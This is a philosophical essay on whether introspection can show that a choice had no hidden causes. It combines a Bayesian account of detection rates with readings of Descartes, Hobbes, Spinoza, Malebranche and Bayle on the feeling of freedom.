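# Whether introspection can show that a choice has no hidden causes, and what complete self-knowledge would require

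## What noticing no cause can and cannot show

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mental states that is not available to an outside observer. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes it as the ability to access one's own mental life. People rely on it to explain their choices, and they often find only their reasons. Some philosophers have taken this as proof that their choices had no other causes. Others answer that introspection shows people only what they notice, so it cannot rule out causes they missed. The dispute goes back at least to Descartes, who appealed to inner experience to defend free will. More recently, psychologists have planted causes and checked whether people notice them, and researchers now do the same with language models.

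Ruth is at a café with a friend and orders tea instead of coffee. When her friend asks why, Ruth says that it is late in the day and coffee after four keeps her awake. Asked whether anything else pushed her to choose tea, she says, "No, nothing made me do it."

### Three claims in one answer

Ruth's answer could mean any of the following:

- I notice no cause of my choice beyond my reasons.
- No cause beyond my reasons influenced my choice.
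- Nothing determined my choice.

The claim about noticing is a report of what Ruth found when she looked, and there is seldom much reason to doubt it. The claim about influence concerns motives and bias. Perhaps her friend had ordered tea first and Ruth followed her lead, or perhaps tea was listed first on the board. If something like that affected Ruth's choice without her noticing, it was a hidden cause. The claim about determination belongs to the debate on free will. Determinism about choice is the view that earlier conditions make each choice the only one that could have followed. Libertarian freedom, which is unrelated to the political movement, requires that some choices not be determined in this way.

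A choice can have a hidden influence without a determining cause, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that, given Ruth's worry about her sleep, she could not have ordered anything else. Then her choice had a determining cause, and she was fully aware of it. Suppose instead that the layout of the board raised the chance of her ordering tea from five in ten to seven in ten, and she never noticed. Then a hidden cause influenced her, but she could still have ordered coffee.

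Reasons also have a history. Ruth's worry may have come from bad nights, and a determinist will trace its history back to before her birth. She cannot introspect any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) explains that philosophers generally reserve the word for a process that reaches a person's present or very recent mental states. So it is best to limit "hidden causes" to the factors that worked alongside her reasons when she chose. The longer history bears on whether anything determined the choice, and it makes that question even harder to settle by introspection.

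### The premise that carries the inference

Written out in steps, the argument from noticing nothing to there being nothing looks like this:

1. I looked for causes of my choice and noticed none beyond my reasons.
2. If a cause beyond my reasons had been at work, I would have noticed it.
3. Therefore no cause beyond my reasons was at work.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. But the first premise is only about what Ruth noticed. To reach a conclusion about what moved her, she also needs the second premise, the completeness assumption that if a cause had been at work, the agent would have noticed it.

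To infer that a choice was free from its having no hidden causes, one needs the further premise that a determined choice always has some cause beyond the agent's reasons. The sleep worry case is a counterexample to that premise. Even if Ruth noticed every cause of her choice and found only her reasons, she could not conclude that another order was possible given those reasons.

Reasoning this way is normal. In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1983), Robert C. Moore gives the example of his belief that he has no older brother. Nobody told him that he has no older brother, and he has not sifted any evidence. He believes that he would know if he had one, and he knows of none. Moore distinguishes this from inferring that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and most birds fly. The premises of that inference can be true and its conclusion false. Someone who learns that Tweety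 is a penguin can still believe that most birds fly, but if Moore learned of an older brother, he would have to give up the belief that he would have known.

Ruth is in the same position as the brother. Finding one cause that she had missed is enough to refute the completeness assumption as a general premise about her choices. She can make a narrower claim, such as that she would notice any *strong* influence, but then she needs grounds for that claim.

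Philosophers have often claimed special authority for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes infallible judgments from self-intimating states. A judgment about one's own mind is infallible if making it guarantees that it is true. A state is self-intimating if being in it guarantees that one judges that one is. Suppose Ruth is infallible about everything she finds in herself, so that if she judges that she wanted to sleep well, she did. She could still have overlooked her wish to fit in with her friend. The completeness assumption requires a guarantee that she notices whatever moved her. Infallibility about the judgment "nothing else moved me" would also be enough, but that judgment is the one in dispute. According to the Encyclopedia, no major philosopher now holds that people have infallible or self-intimating knowledge of the causes of their decisions, and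 perhaps none ever did.

### How much a silent search is worth

Ruth's report still has some value as evidence. If she sometimes notices outside influences, then noticing none should lower the probability that one affected her choice. We can use a little probability theory to calculate by how much.

Let *h* be the probability, before Ruth looks inward, that some cause beyond her reasons was at work. Let *d* be her detection rate, the share of cases with a cause at work in which she notices and reports it. Assume for now that she has no false alarms: she never reports a cause that was not there. She can then come up empty in two ways. Either a cause was at work and she missed it, which has probability *h*(1 − *d*), or no such cause was at work, which has probability 1 − *h*. Together these add up to 1 − *hd*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a cause was at work, given that she noticed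 nothing, is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

The values below are only an illustration. Nobody measured them.

| Probability before looking (*h*) | After noticing nothing, *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0 |

The middle row can be checked by counting. Suppose 50 of 100 choices have an outside cause. At a detection rate of 0.2, Ruth notices the cause in 10 of the 50 and misses it in 40. She therefore notices no cause in 90 choices, but 40 of those 90, or 44 percent, have one. At a detection rate of 0.9, she misses only 5 causes, so 5 of the 55 choices in which she notices no cause have one, or about 9 percent.

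The poor detector has learned very little, since her probability moved only from 0.50 to 0.44. The title of an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, states the general point. Without "as a limit", the slogan would be false, because failing to find something one had any chance of finding is always some evidence against it. But that evidence shrinks to zero as the chance of finding it does.

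In the bottom row, a person who catches nine causes in ten, and who started out thinking an outside influence very likely, should still give it nearly even odds after noticing none. So two people can agree about how good Ruth's introspection is and still reasonably disagree about how likely it is that she missed an influence, because they began with different views of how common such influences are.

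If Ruth sometimes blames influences that played no part in her choice, then her reporting no influence is weaker evidence that there was none. It is no evidence if she is as likely to report an influence when there is none as when there is one.

The probability reaches zero only in the last column, where the detection rate *d* is 1, which is the completeness assumption expressed as a number. It would also be zero if *h* were zero to begin with, but that assumes the conclusion. Introspection can make a hidden cause less likely whenever *d* is above zero, but certifying its absence means giving grounds that rule it out, and that requires completeness.

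That standard may be too strict, since people claim to know plenty of things without the probability of the alternative being exactly zero. Ruth could say that she never meant to certify anything and that a detection rate of 0.99 is good enough for her, which in a café it probably is. But she would still need a reason to think that her rate is 0.99 and not 0.2.

### Why she cannot work out the rate from inside

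In *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, the psychologist Mazor describes a shopper looking for a durian, a tropical fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing and is inclined to conclude that the shop has none, but wonders whether something is wrong with their nose. They sniff a mandarin, smell it perfectly well, and are now confident that there are no durians. The mandarin provided no information about the shop's stock of durians, but smelling it showed that the shopper's nose was working, which the conclusion depended on.

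To test her introspection, Ruth would need a cause that she knew on other grounds to be at work, and she has no obvious one. She can remember snapping at a colleague and realising that she was hungry, or buying a coat and realising that the assistant had flattered her into it. She might list twenty such episodes, each included because she noticed the cause. Her detection rate was 1 if she missed no causes in that time and 0.2 if she missed eighty. Her list would be the same either way, because she cannot count the causes she missed.

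Sometimes Ruth later learns of a cause she missed. The friend may remark that she always orders whatever the person ahead of her ordered. This is useful, but it came from watching her behaviour, and it can only set an upper limit on the share of causes she notices. If Ruth noticed twenty causes and has since learned of five that she missed, her rate over that period was at most 20 out of 25, or 0.8. Learning of more misses from that period would lower the limit, but learning of none would not establish a minimum rate.

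Ruth may also have partial information about how likely she was to notice an influence on her choice. Mazor discusses experiments in which people say whether a faint image appeared on a screen. When researchers make the image hard to see by occupying people's attention, people's confidence in a "no" answer better predicts whether they are right than when the image itself is degraded. This is possibly because people can tell when their attention lapsed but not when the information never reached them. If choices work similarly, Ruth might know that she ordered in a hurry and give less weight to having noticed no cause. She would have no such warning about an influence that never came within reach of her attention.

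The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when searchers who hear nothing cannot tell whether their equipment is working. After the plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons attached to its flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated a 0.77 probability that the ships would have detected a beacon if the wreck had been in the area they covered. They capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because past estimates had tended to be optimistic, and they allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed one or both beacons. By the formula above, if an area had started with a 0.5 probability of containing the wreck, that probability would fall to about 0.19.

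The ships had thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay. When French investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed, in which case the ships had no chance of hearing them. The searchers could not have learned this from thirty-one days of silence, because they would have heard nothing whether the beacons were dead directly below them or working somewhere else. Later searchers could tell that their sonar was working because it picked up oil drums and other small objects on the sea floor.

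The beacons also show that looking again may not help, because whatever hid a cause on Ruth's first look is likely to hide it on the next. If each look were an independent attempt with a detection rate of 0.2, ten looks would catch a cause about nine times in ten. But suppose, again as an illustration, that one outside cause in five is a kind she cannot notice at all. If she starts from even odds, no amount of looking will bring the probability of a hidden cause below about 0.17.

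The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility of using the word "introspection" only for whatever process tells people about their current thoughts and experiences, and treating their beliefs about what caused their choices as the product of something else. That may well be right, and it would mean that many errors now attributed to introspection have another source. But it doesn't support the argument that a choice had no hidden cause because the person noticed none. If introspection doesn't detect causes, its detection rate for them is zero, and Ruth's noticing no cause doesn't change the probability that there was one.

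Introspection can be checked from outside, at least for some causes. McKilliam notes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people think errors about conscious experience are difficult, if not impossible, to detect. Errors about the causes of choices are easier to detect in one respect, because an experimenter can introduce a cause and know that it is there. The experimenter can then measure how often people notice it, though the resulting detection rate applies only to that sort of cause in those circumstances.

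None of this proves that Ruth's detection rate is below 1, and perhaps she does notice everything that moves her. But that would not be enough to certify that her choice had no hidden causes. On a definition that Mazor takes from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, in cases where only presence leaves evidence, a person knows *whether* something is so provided that she would know if it were so and knows that she would. Ruth would therefore have to miss nothing that moves her and know that she misses nothing, a condition we can call self-transparency.

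Ruth cannot learn the second part by counting her successes. The alternative is a priori knowledge, which comes from understanding what a thing is, not from observing its states. We know that all triangles have three sides without inspecting each one. If minds were by nature such that nothing could influence them unnoticed, Ruth could know that her detection rate was 1 without testing it. Introspection would still supply the premise that she noticed nothing, but the completeness assumption would rest on a theory of what minds are.

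## Descartes's appeal to inner experience and the first replies, 1641–1677

The French philosopher René Descartes came close to holding the theory of mind that Ruth needs, in which nothing could influence her without her noticing. He thought that nobody can have a thought without being aware of it, and that people know by inner experience that they are free. Ruth could combine these claims to argue that, because she is aware of everything in her mind and finds nothing there that forces her, nothing does. Descartes doesn't make this argument himself, and he would have had trouble defending it, because several things he says elsewhere count against it.

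### What Descartes claims to experience

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes tries to doubt whatever he can and then rebuild his knowledge on what survives. In the Fourth Meditation he argues that people make mistakes because the will ranges more widely than the intellect, so they pass judgment on matters they don't understand. He defines the will as our ability to do a thing or not to do it, or rather as our being moved towards what the intellect presents while "we feel we are not being determined in that direction by any external force".

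Translators differ over that last clause. Neumann (2021), in *Descartes' Experience of Freedom*, quotes a version in which "we do not feel we are determined by any external force". The position of "not" matters because Ruth can fail to feel a force without feeling that there is none. The Latin, *a nulla vi externa nos ad id determinari sentiamus*, attaches the negative to the force (roughly, "by no external force do we feel ourselves determined to it") and seems to allow either reading. If Descartes means only that we lack a feeling, then a force that nobody felt would leave our freedom intact, but if he means that we perceive an absence, he needs to explain how we do so.

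Descartes does not say, on either reading, that a free choice has no cause. He says he can be free without being able to choose either side. The more he inclines to one side, because he clearly sees that the true and the good are there or because God has disposed his innermost thoughts that way, the more freely he chooses it. He calls indifference, the state of having no reason to prefer either side, the lowest degree of freedom. His example is his discovery that he existed. He could not help judging it true, but no external force compelled him. His will inclined that way because he understood so clearly. By the same reasoning, Ruth's worry about her sleep could determine her order without making it any less free.

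In *Libra*, Lennon reads Descartes as a compatibilist, someone who thinks a choice can be free even though something determines it. But Descartes's words about being able to do or not do something sound more like libertarian freedom. Cottingham's *Cartesian Autonomy* begins from the two seemingly incompatible accounts of freedom in the Fourth Meditation.

Three years later, in *The Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes put more weight on experience. He writes that our freedom to give or withhold assent is so obvious that it belongs among the first and most common notions born with us. He recalls that even when he supposed an all-powerful creator was deceiving him in every way, he was conscious of being free not to believe whatever was uncertain. Nothing we can know, he says, is more evident than what he could not doubt even then.

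Descartes then admits that freedom is hard to reconcile with God's having ordained everything in advance. He says we would sin in thinking that we could do anything God had not ordained. He does not try to explain how both can be true, because he thinks our finite minds cannot comprehend how God's infinite power leaves free actions undetermined. But he holds that we are so conscious of our "liberty and indifference" that we comprehend nothing more clearly, and that it would be absurd to doubt what we experience in ourselves because we cannot grasp something we know to be beyond us.

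Descartes's official position is that his freedom is self-evident, like the principle that adding equals to equals gives equals, and not something he infers from a feeling. To show how well this belief stands up to doubt, he recalls supposing that his creator might be deceiving him. The episode establishes less than he thinks, because he could not doubt that he was withholding assent, but to know that this act was undetermined he would also have to know that nothing was making him withhold it. A creator able to deceive him about arithmetic could presumably make him hesitate and let him think the hesitation was his own.

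Neumann considers something like this case, in which God or an evil spirit secretly causes Descartes's decisions, and argues that the experience of freedom would be the same. He concludes that hidden causes are irrelevant, because Descartes is concerned with how the mind experiences its own willing. That may be the best reading of Descartes, but it means the experience no longer counts as evidence about causes. Neumann also quotes, at second hand from the scholar C. P. Ragland, a passage in which Descartes considers a stricter definition of freedom, under which a will is not free if any power can bend it, even one the person is unaware of. Descartes says that no created thing could be free in that sense, given an all-powerful creator. Here he seems to protect freedom by allowing for hidden causes, without claiming to have observed that there are none.

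### Being aware of a thought and knowing what it did

Descartes does once infer that he lacks something because he does not find it in himself, though the case is not about choice. In the Third Meditation he asks whether he has a power to keep himself in existence from one moment to the next. If he had, he writes, "I should beyond doubt be conscious of it." He finds no such power and concludes that he depends on some other being. This is Ruth's inference, with the completeness assumption stated openly. But he restricts it to the part of himself that thinks, and his conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to extend the inference to outside causes, because it means that something else sustains him at every moment and that he had to discover this by argument, since he could not feel it.

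The theologian Antoine Arnauld, whose objections Descartes published with the *Meditations*, rejected the assumption that the mind is conscious of everything in it. He said that an infant in the womb has the power of thinking but is not conscious of it. Descartes replied that the assumption was self-evident. He argued that nothing belongs to the mind, considered as a thinking thing, except thoughts and what depends on them, and that we are conscious of every thought at the moment we have it. The infant, he said, is aware of its thoughts but does not remember them afterwards. In the *Principles*, Descartes defines a thought as whatever takes place in us in such a way that we are immediately conscious of it, and he counts willing, imagining and sensing as thoughts along with understanding.

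This gives him a kind of a priori knowledge, since he can rule out unconscious thoughts without looking for any. But the definition does not rule out unnoticed causes of Ruth's choice. If some process in her brain pushed her towards tea without her awareness, Descartes would deny that it was a thought, but it would still have influenced her. He also believed that the body can interfere with the will. Neumann cites a 1645 letter to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia in which he acknowledges that a sick body can impede reasoning and prevent the will from being free.

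Suppose, though, that every influence on Ruth was a thought in Descartes's sense. She was aware of hearing her friend order tea, but not that hearing it affected her own order. Descartes's doctrine guarantees that she knows which thoughts she has, but not that she knows which of them influenced her choice. This is the most serious gap, since it remains even if everything he says about awareness is true. A defender could answer that being influenced by a thought is itself a mental event, and so another thought of which Ruth must be aware. But one thought might influence another without there being a third thought about the influence, and Descartes's definition gives no reason to think otherwise.

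Descartes's answer about the infant creates a further problem for Ruth. If thoughts can vanish from memory, she might have been fully aware of wanting to fit in with her friend and have forgotten it by the time her friend asked.

Descartes also says that we are always actually conscious of the mind's acts, but sometimes only potentially conscious of its faculties, or powers. We become conscious of a faculty when we set about using it, so if we cannot become conscious of a faculty, we can deny that we have it. That test may suit the power of keeping oneself in existence, which Descartes could at least try to use. It is less helpful with a tendency to copy one's friends, because Ruth never sets about using that tendency and could have it for years without noticing it.

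Arnauld had also asked whether Descartes knew himself completely enough to conclude that his mind was distinct from his body. Descartes replied that he did not need adequate knowledge, meaning knowledge of every property a thing has, and that nobody could be sure of having it. He thought a created mind may have adequate knowledge of many things, but can never know that it does unless God reveals it. To know this on its own, the mind would need a power of knowing equal to God's infinite power, because it would have to be sure that God had put nothing more in the thing than it knew to be there. Descartes allowed that he himself might have many properties he was not yet aware of.

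Descartes is talking here about the properties of things, and perhaps he would have made an exception for passing thoughts. Still, the case closely resembles self-transparency. He thought that a created mind could know everything about a thing, but could not know without help that its knowledge was complete.

### Hobbes asks for a proof

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who also wrote objections to the *Meditations*, complained that Descartes had assumed the freedom of the will without proof, and against the opinion of the Calvinists, Protestants who believed in predestination. Descartes replied that he had assumed only what we all experience in ourselves and what is evident by the natural light, his name for our God-given ability to see obvious truths. He acknowledged that many people cannot grasp how God's foreordaining leaves room for freedom, but said that anyone who simply looks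 at himself finds in his own experience that "will and freedom are one and the same thing".

Descartes's appeal to inner experience gives Hobbes very little to disagree with and no reason to change his mind, since Hobbes too could look at himself and find that he willed things. If freedom is only willing, then experience does reveal it, but a determinist can accept everything Descartes reports, because a will with causes is still a will. If freedom requires something more, such as a will that nothing determined, then Descartes has to say how experience shows this.

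Hobbes went on to attack the "great illumination" that had made Descartes so sure of his own existence. He called it a metaphor that proves nothing, because everyone who is free from doubt claims to have it, and a person who is wrong is as strongly inclined to affirm his belief as a person who knows. Descartes conceded that perhaps not everyone who thinks he has this clarity really has it, but insisted that it is very different from an obstinate opinion. Even if Descartes was right, an obstinate person cannot discover his mistake by examining how sure he feels. The same problem arises when someone feels sure that nothing influenced a choice.

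Hobbes later illustrated the point during a long dispute with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop who defended free will. In *The Questions Concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance* (1656), he describes a wooden top that boys keep spinning with a whip. It runs from wall to wall and sometimes hits people on the shins. If the top were aware of its motion, Hobbes says, it would think its own will caused the motion, unless it felt what lashed it. He asks whether a man is any wiser when he runs to one place for a church post and to another for a bargain, thinking that his will is the only cause because he does not see the lashings that cause his will.

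The top is right that it is moving and that it feels no whip, but it wrongly assumes that it would have felt a whip if there were one. Hobbes allows that the top might have felt the lash and so avoided this mistake. His example therefore does not imply that every agent is ignorant of every cause, and it does not show how often people notice what moves them.

### Spinoza's stone

In October 1674 the German mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus wrote to the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza about free will. According to an editor's summary in Spinoza's *Correspondence*, Tschirnhaus tried to reconcile Descartes and Spinoza by saying that they mean different things by "free" and that each is right in his own sense. On this account, Descartes calls a person free if no cause constrains them.

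Spinoza was not satisfied with that settlement. He calls a thing free when it exists and acts purely from the necessity of its own nature, and constrained when something else determines it. Only God is free in the full sense. External causes determine all created things to exist and act in a fixed way. Spinoza's example is a stone that keeps moving after someone has pushed it. He supposes that the stone can think as it moves, and knows that it is striving as hard as it can to go on moving. "Being conscious merely of its own endeavour and not at all indifferent", it would believe that it was completely free and that it kept moving only because it wanted to. He says this is the human freedom that everyone boasts of having, in which people are conscious of their desires but ignorant of the causes that determine them.

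The letter continues with human examples, in the long extract that Rudolf Steiner quotes in *Philosophy of Spiritual Activity*. A baby believes it freely wants milk, an angry boy that he freely wants revenge, and a coward that he freely wants to run away. A drunk man believes he speaks by his own free choice, but when sober he wishes he had kept quiet.

The boys keep whipping Hobbes's top while it spins, so a more sensitive top could feel the cause of its motion. The push that set the stone moving is over before the stone begins to think about its motion, so the stone would not find the push however carefully it examined its present state. The push corresponds to the bad nights behind Ruth's worry about her sleep, or to whatever caused them. The top and the drunk man have hidden causes in the narrower sense, since the whip and the wine are still acting when the top moves and the man speaks.

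If a second stone began to move without being pushed and, like the first, was aware only of its own striving, both stones would believe that nothing had pushed them, but only the second would be right. Because the striving feels the same with or without a push, the feeling gives neither stone a reason to think that there was no push.

Spinoza gets this result by supposing that the stone is aware of nothing except its striving. That is enough to refute the claim that feeling free guarantees that nothing determined one's action, but it does not show that people resemble the stone. Ruth, for instance, may notice some of the causes of her choice. Spinoza needs his human examples to show the resemblance. The best is the drunk man, who revises his own verdict when he sobers up. But a defender of Descartes could fairly object that babies, cowards and drunks are poor evidence of what people notice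 when they choose carefully.

The example also does not prove that all choices are determined, because it does not rule out the second stone. Spinoza asserts that external causes determine every created thing before he introduces the stone. The stone illustrates that doctrine and cannot also serve as evidence for it. His arguments for determinism are in the *Ethics*, which his friends published in 1677, a few months after his death. There he argues that everything follows necessarily from God's nature, and that each finite thing, including each act of will, has a cause that itself has a cause, and so on without end. A reader who rejects those arguments can accept everything about the stone and still believe in libertarian freedom, but she cannot cite the feeling of freedom as proof of it.

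The *Ethics* also explains why people believe so firmly that they are free. In the appendix to its first part, Spinoza says that they are conscious of what they want but never think of the causes that dispose them to want it. In the second part, he compares this mistake to believing that the sun is about two hundred feet away because it looks that near. The mistake comes from not knowing the true distance rather than from how the sun looks, and the sun looks just as near after people learn the distance. If the comparison holds, a convinced determinist should expect to go on feeling free, and that feeling is no sign that she is wrong.

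The third part of Spinoza's *Ethics* repeats the examples of the baby, the coward and the drunk, and also gives an argument from dreams. Someone who dreams of speaking believes in the dream that he is speaking by free decision, though he may not be speaking at all. Spinoza thinks it absurd that the mind makes two kinds of decision, imaginary ones in dreams and free ones in waking life. He concludes that what we call a free decision is nothing more than the imagining or remembering that goes with it. A follower of Descartes can reply that the two kinds do differ, even if the dreamer cannot tell them apart, but a person who relies on what deciding feels like as evidence of freedom needs to be able to tell.

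In the letter, Spinoza also traces our belief in freedom to weak desires, which we can easily check by calling something else to mind. We notice ourselves doing this and conclude that we are free in general, even though stronger desires regularly defeat us. This is at least plausible. Ruth can easily pass up a biscuit by remembering that dinner is in an hour, and the experience may well make her feel in charge of choices where she has much less control. The explanation also answers Descartes, whose favourite evidence of freedom was that he could withhold his assent. Withholding assent could itself be the effect of another thought strong enough to produce it.

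### A stone that deliberates

The obvious Cartesian reply is that Spinoza's stone does not deliberate. It strives in only one direction, with no alternatives in view, no reasons to compare and no power to suspend judgment while it looks for better reasons. Descartes says that nobody praises an automaton for moving precisely, because it does so by necessity. He thinks we deserve more credit for embracing the truth because we do so freely.

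Steiner, an Austrian philosopher writing in the 1890s, similarly complained that Spinoza overlooks that a person can be conscious of the causes that guide him as well as of his action. The baby knows nothing of the processes that make it want milk, but a scientist in a laboratory or a statesman in a difficult negotiation may know why he acts. Steiner sees a profound difference between knowing and not knowing. He asks whether a motive that I recognise and fully understand compels me in the same way as the process that makes a baby cry.

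This is a good objection to treating all human action like the motion of a stone. Deliberation probably does let people notice some influences they would otherwise miss. If Ruth asks herself whether she is only copying her friend, she may find that she is. But Steiner's scientist knows some of his motives, and he would have to know all of them to rule out a hidden cause. Steiner himself does not think reasoning is enough to make an action free. He says that if a rational decision arises in me with the same necessity as hunger and thirst, my freedom is an illusion.

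We can give the stone whatever it lacks, including two paths, reasons for taking each, and the ability to wait while it thinks them over. We can also make the push act on the stone's deliberation instead of its motion, so that the reasons for going left come to mind first and seem a little weightier. The stone then compares its reasons, finds those for the left stronger, and goes left. If asked whether anything made it do so, it would describe its deliberation accurately but leave out the push. A generation later, Pierre Bayle's weathercock and Leibniz's magnetic needle also move as they wish and do not notice what moves them.

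Descartes could still say that a person who deliberates is aware of a power to choose either way, while the stone is aware only of its own striving. If people do perceive such a power, the comparison with the stone fails. But a person who chooses takes only one of the options. Ruth experienced ordering tea, and she may have felt able to order coffee. That feeling doesn't settle whether she could have ordered coffee with everything else exactly as it was, since the deliberating stone would feel just as able to go right.

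## Malebranche, Bayle and Leibniz on complete self-knowledge, 1674–1710

Geometers can work out a triangle's properties from what a triangle is. If Ruth could work out what her mind was able to do from an understanding of what a mind is, she would not have to rely on feeling able to order coffee. The French priest Nicolas Malebranche, who accepted much of Descartes's philosophy, thought that nobody could work out the soul's abilities this way. He argued this in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) and again in his *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion* (1688), where the philosopher Theodore instructs his friend Aristes.

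### What a clear idea of the soul would give

Theodore can study the idea of extension, meaning length, breadth and depth, and see that similar triangles have proportional sides without measuring any. But he says, "I am entirely unintelligible to myself." He learns by inner sense that he exists, thinks, wills and suffers, but not what he is, what his thinking and willing consist in, or how these states are related.

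Malebranche explains the difference by placing ideas in God's mind, where they serve as patterns for creation. He thinks people do geometry by seeing God's idea of extension. He thinks God must also have an idea of the soul but has not shown it to us, so we know the soul only through consciousness, or "inner sensation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* (2002) notes that this reverses Descartes's view that we know the nature of the mind better than the nature of body.

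According to Malebranche, if Theodore had a clear idea of his soul, he could know how sweet harmony is without going to a concert, and how a fruit tastes without ever eating it. Malebranche says elsewhere that a man who had never eaten a melon or seen red could consult his supposed idea of the soul and never discover that he was capable of those sensations. By contrast, a geometer who has never seen a seven-sided figure can still prove that its angles add up to 900 degrees.

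This kind of understanding differs from vivid experience. Theodore says that God knows perfectly well what pain is, since he causes it, but doesn't feel it, because feeling it would make him unhappy. People, by contrast, feel pain keenly without knowing what state of the soul it is.

A clear idea of the soul would also reveal how its states are related. A geometer can compare two lengths exactly, but Malebranche observes that we cannot do the same for two shades of one colour, let alone for a colour and a taste. The relation that matters for Ruth is influence. She could be conscious of all her thoughts, as Descartes held that we are, and still not know whether hearing her friend order tea contributed to her wanting it. A clear idea of the soul might let her find out, if she could derive from it how a desire depends on a perception, as a geometer derives how the sides of a triangle depend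 on its angles.

Even a clear idea of the soul would not tell Ruth everything. In *Self-Knowledge in Descartes and Malebranche*, Nolan and Whipple (2005) note two limits on what Malebranche claims for geometry. He thinks that a person could work out the properties of any given shape, but that no one can know all the shapes a body could have, because there are infinitely many. He also thinks that no one can work out the actual shape of a particular body without looking at it. He admits that he knows the properties of extension but not the inner arrangement of parts that makes something marble rather than brick. By the same standard, a clear idea of the soul would tell Ruth what souls can do, but she would still need introspection to find out what state hers was in at the café.

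It might let her prove or disprove the completeness assumption, which is that nothing can influence a soul without its noticing.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, for Malebranche, we have no science of the soul as certain as physics because we lack a clear idea of it. Geometry is a better comparison than physics, because Malebranche thinks God chose the laws of motion and people have to learn them from experience, a point Nolan and Whipple credit to Nicholas Jolley and Tad Schmaltz. He thinks the same of the laws that join the soul to the body. If so, Ruth could understand perfectly what a soul is and still not know how her brain might affect her choices.

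### Why Malebranche still trusts the feeling of freedom

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malebranche thinks it is obvious by inner sensation that we are free, in the strong sense that nothing outside us determines what we do. Given the views described above, one would expect him to say instead that we cannot tell by introspection whether we are free.

Malebranche needs this freedom because he is an occasionalist, someone who believes that God is the only true cause and that created things only provide occasions for God to act. When Ruth decides to lift her cup, God, not her decision, moves her arm. If God also caused her sinful choices, he would seem to be responsible for sin. Malebranche answers that God gives us an inclination towards the good in general and directs it to particular goods, but leaves us free to consent or not. We can settle for the good in front of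 us, or suspend our consent and look for something better.

If God causes everything, it is hard to see how consent can be up to us. Malebranche first suggested that by consenting we turn our inclination towards an object, but he also said that God does the turning. He later described consent as resting with a particular good, a kind of inactivity. Someone who merely stops does not seem to produce anything, and so does not compete with God as a cause. The Encyclopedia reports that scholars still disagree about whether this final account works. Schmaltz defends it as coherent, while Sean Greenberg argues that it is not fully consistent.

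Malebranche may also not be entitled to cite inner sensation at all. He could say that it shows us that we have certain states without showing us their nature, and that we know we are free without understanding our freedom. That is reasonable for the act of consent, since Ruth can know by inner sensation that she settled on tea or paused to reconsider. But the claim that nothing outside her determined her consent is about how it relates to other things, and Theodore denies that he can discover even the relations among his own states by contemplating them. He also says that he cannot recognise any of his faculties or capacities by turning inward, and the power to suspend consent seems to be one of them.

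Occasionalism makes the problem worse. Malebranche believes that God produces Ruth's sensations and moves her arm, and that she feels none of this activity. It seems to her that the hot cup warms her hand, but Malebranche tells her not to trust that appearance. So if God also produced her consent, she would have no reason to expect to notice. Malebranche exempts consent on the theological ground that God cannot be the author of sin, not on the evidence of introspection.

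### Nolan and Whipple's defence of Descartes

Nolan and Whipple think that Malebranche's attack fails as an internal criticism of Descartes, because it depends on a standard that Descartes did not accept. They set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If we had a clear idea of a thing, we could know any of its possible states a priori.
2. We cannot know the mind's sensory states, such as pain or the taste of melon, a priori.
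3. Therefore we do not have a clear idea of the mind.

Nolan and Whipple reject the first premise on Descartes's behalf. He thinks that a person has a clear idea of the mind once she understands it as a thinking thing. She then experiences its particular states and understands each as a way of thinking. Nolan and Whipple call this "bottom-up" knowledge. Descartes holds that we perceive a pain clearly and distinctly when we regard it merely as a sensation, and he can deny that it has any further nature that God knows and we don't. He can also say that pain feels as it does simply because God willed it.

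They also object to the comparison with geometry. Descartes denied that perfect triangles exist in nature, and on their reading he treats geometrical figures as idealisations of bodies. The proper counterpart to the taste of a pineapple would be a state of some actual body, such as the inner arrangement of a piece of marble. Malebranche admits that he cannot derive such a state, so our idea of body also fails his test. For Descartes, knowledge had to consist of clear and distinct perceptions that God guarantees to be true, but it did not have to form a large deductive system. There may be much less to derive about the mind than about extension because the mind is simple and has no parts to compare.

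The point about marble seems right, and it weakens Malebranche's claim that we know body so much better than mind. But the defence succeeds by setting a low standard for a clear idea. If Ruth can have one just by understanding that she is a thinking thing, she can't learn from it which of her thoughts influenced which. She has to learn that from experience, and she may miss something.

Nolan and Whipple list the freedom of the will among the few truths about the mind that Descartes can know a priori. This would help Ruth only if a free will were one that nothing could influence without being noticed, and Descartes did not define freedom that way.

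### Bayle's weathercock

The French philosopher Pierre Bayle, who called Malebranche the premier philosopher of the age, argued that we would feel just as free even if all our choices came from outside us. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz quotes this argument at length in the *Theodicy* (1710).

Bayle begins by arguing that we are clearly aware that we exist but cannot tell from this awareness whether we exist by our own power or whether something else keeps us in being. He accepts the doctrine that God creates us afresh at every moment. He says the pagans wrongly thought that substances exist by their own power, and suggests they did so because people are conscious of existing but not of the action that sustains them. In the same way, we know that we will something, but not whether we produced that act of will or received it from whatever gives us our existence.

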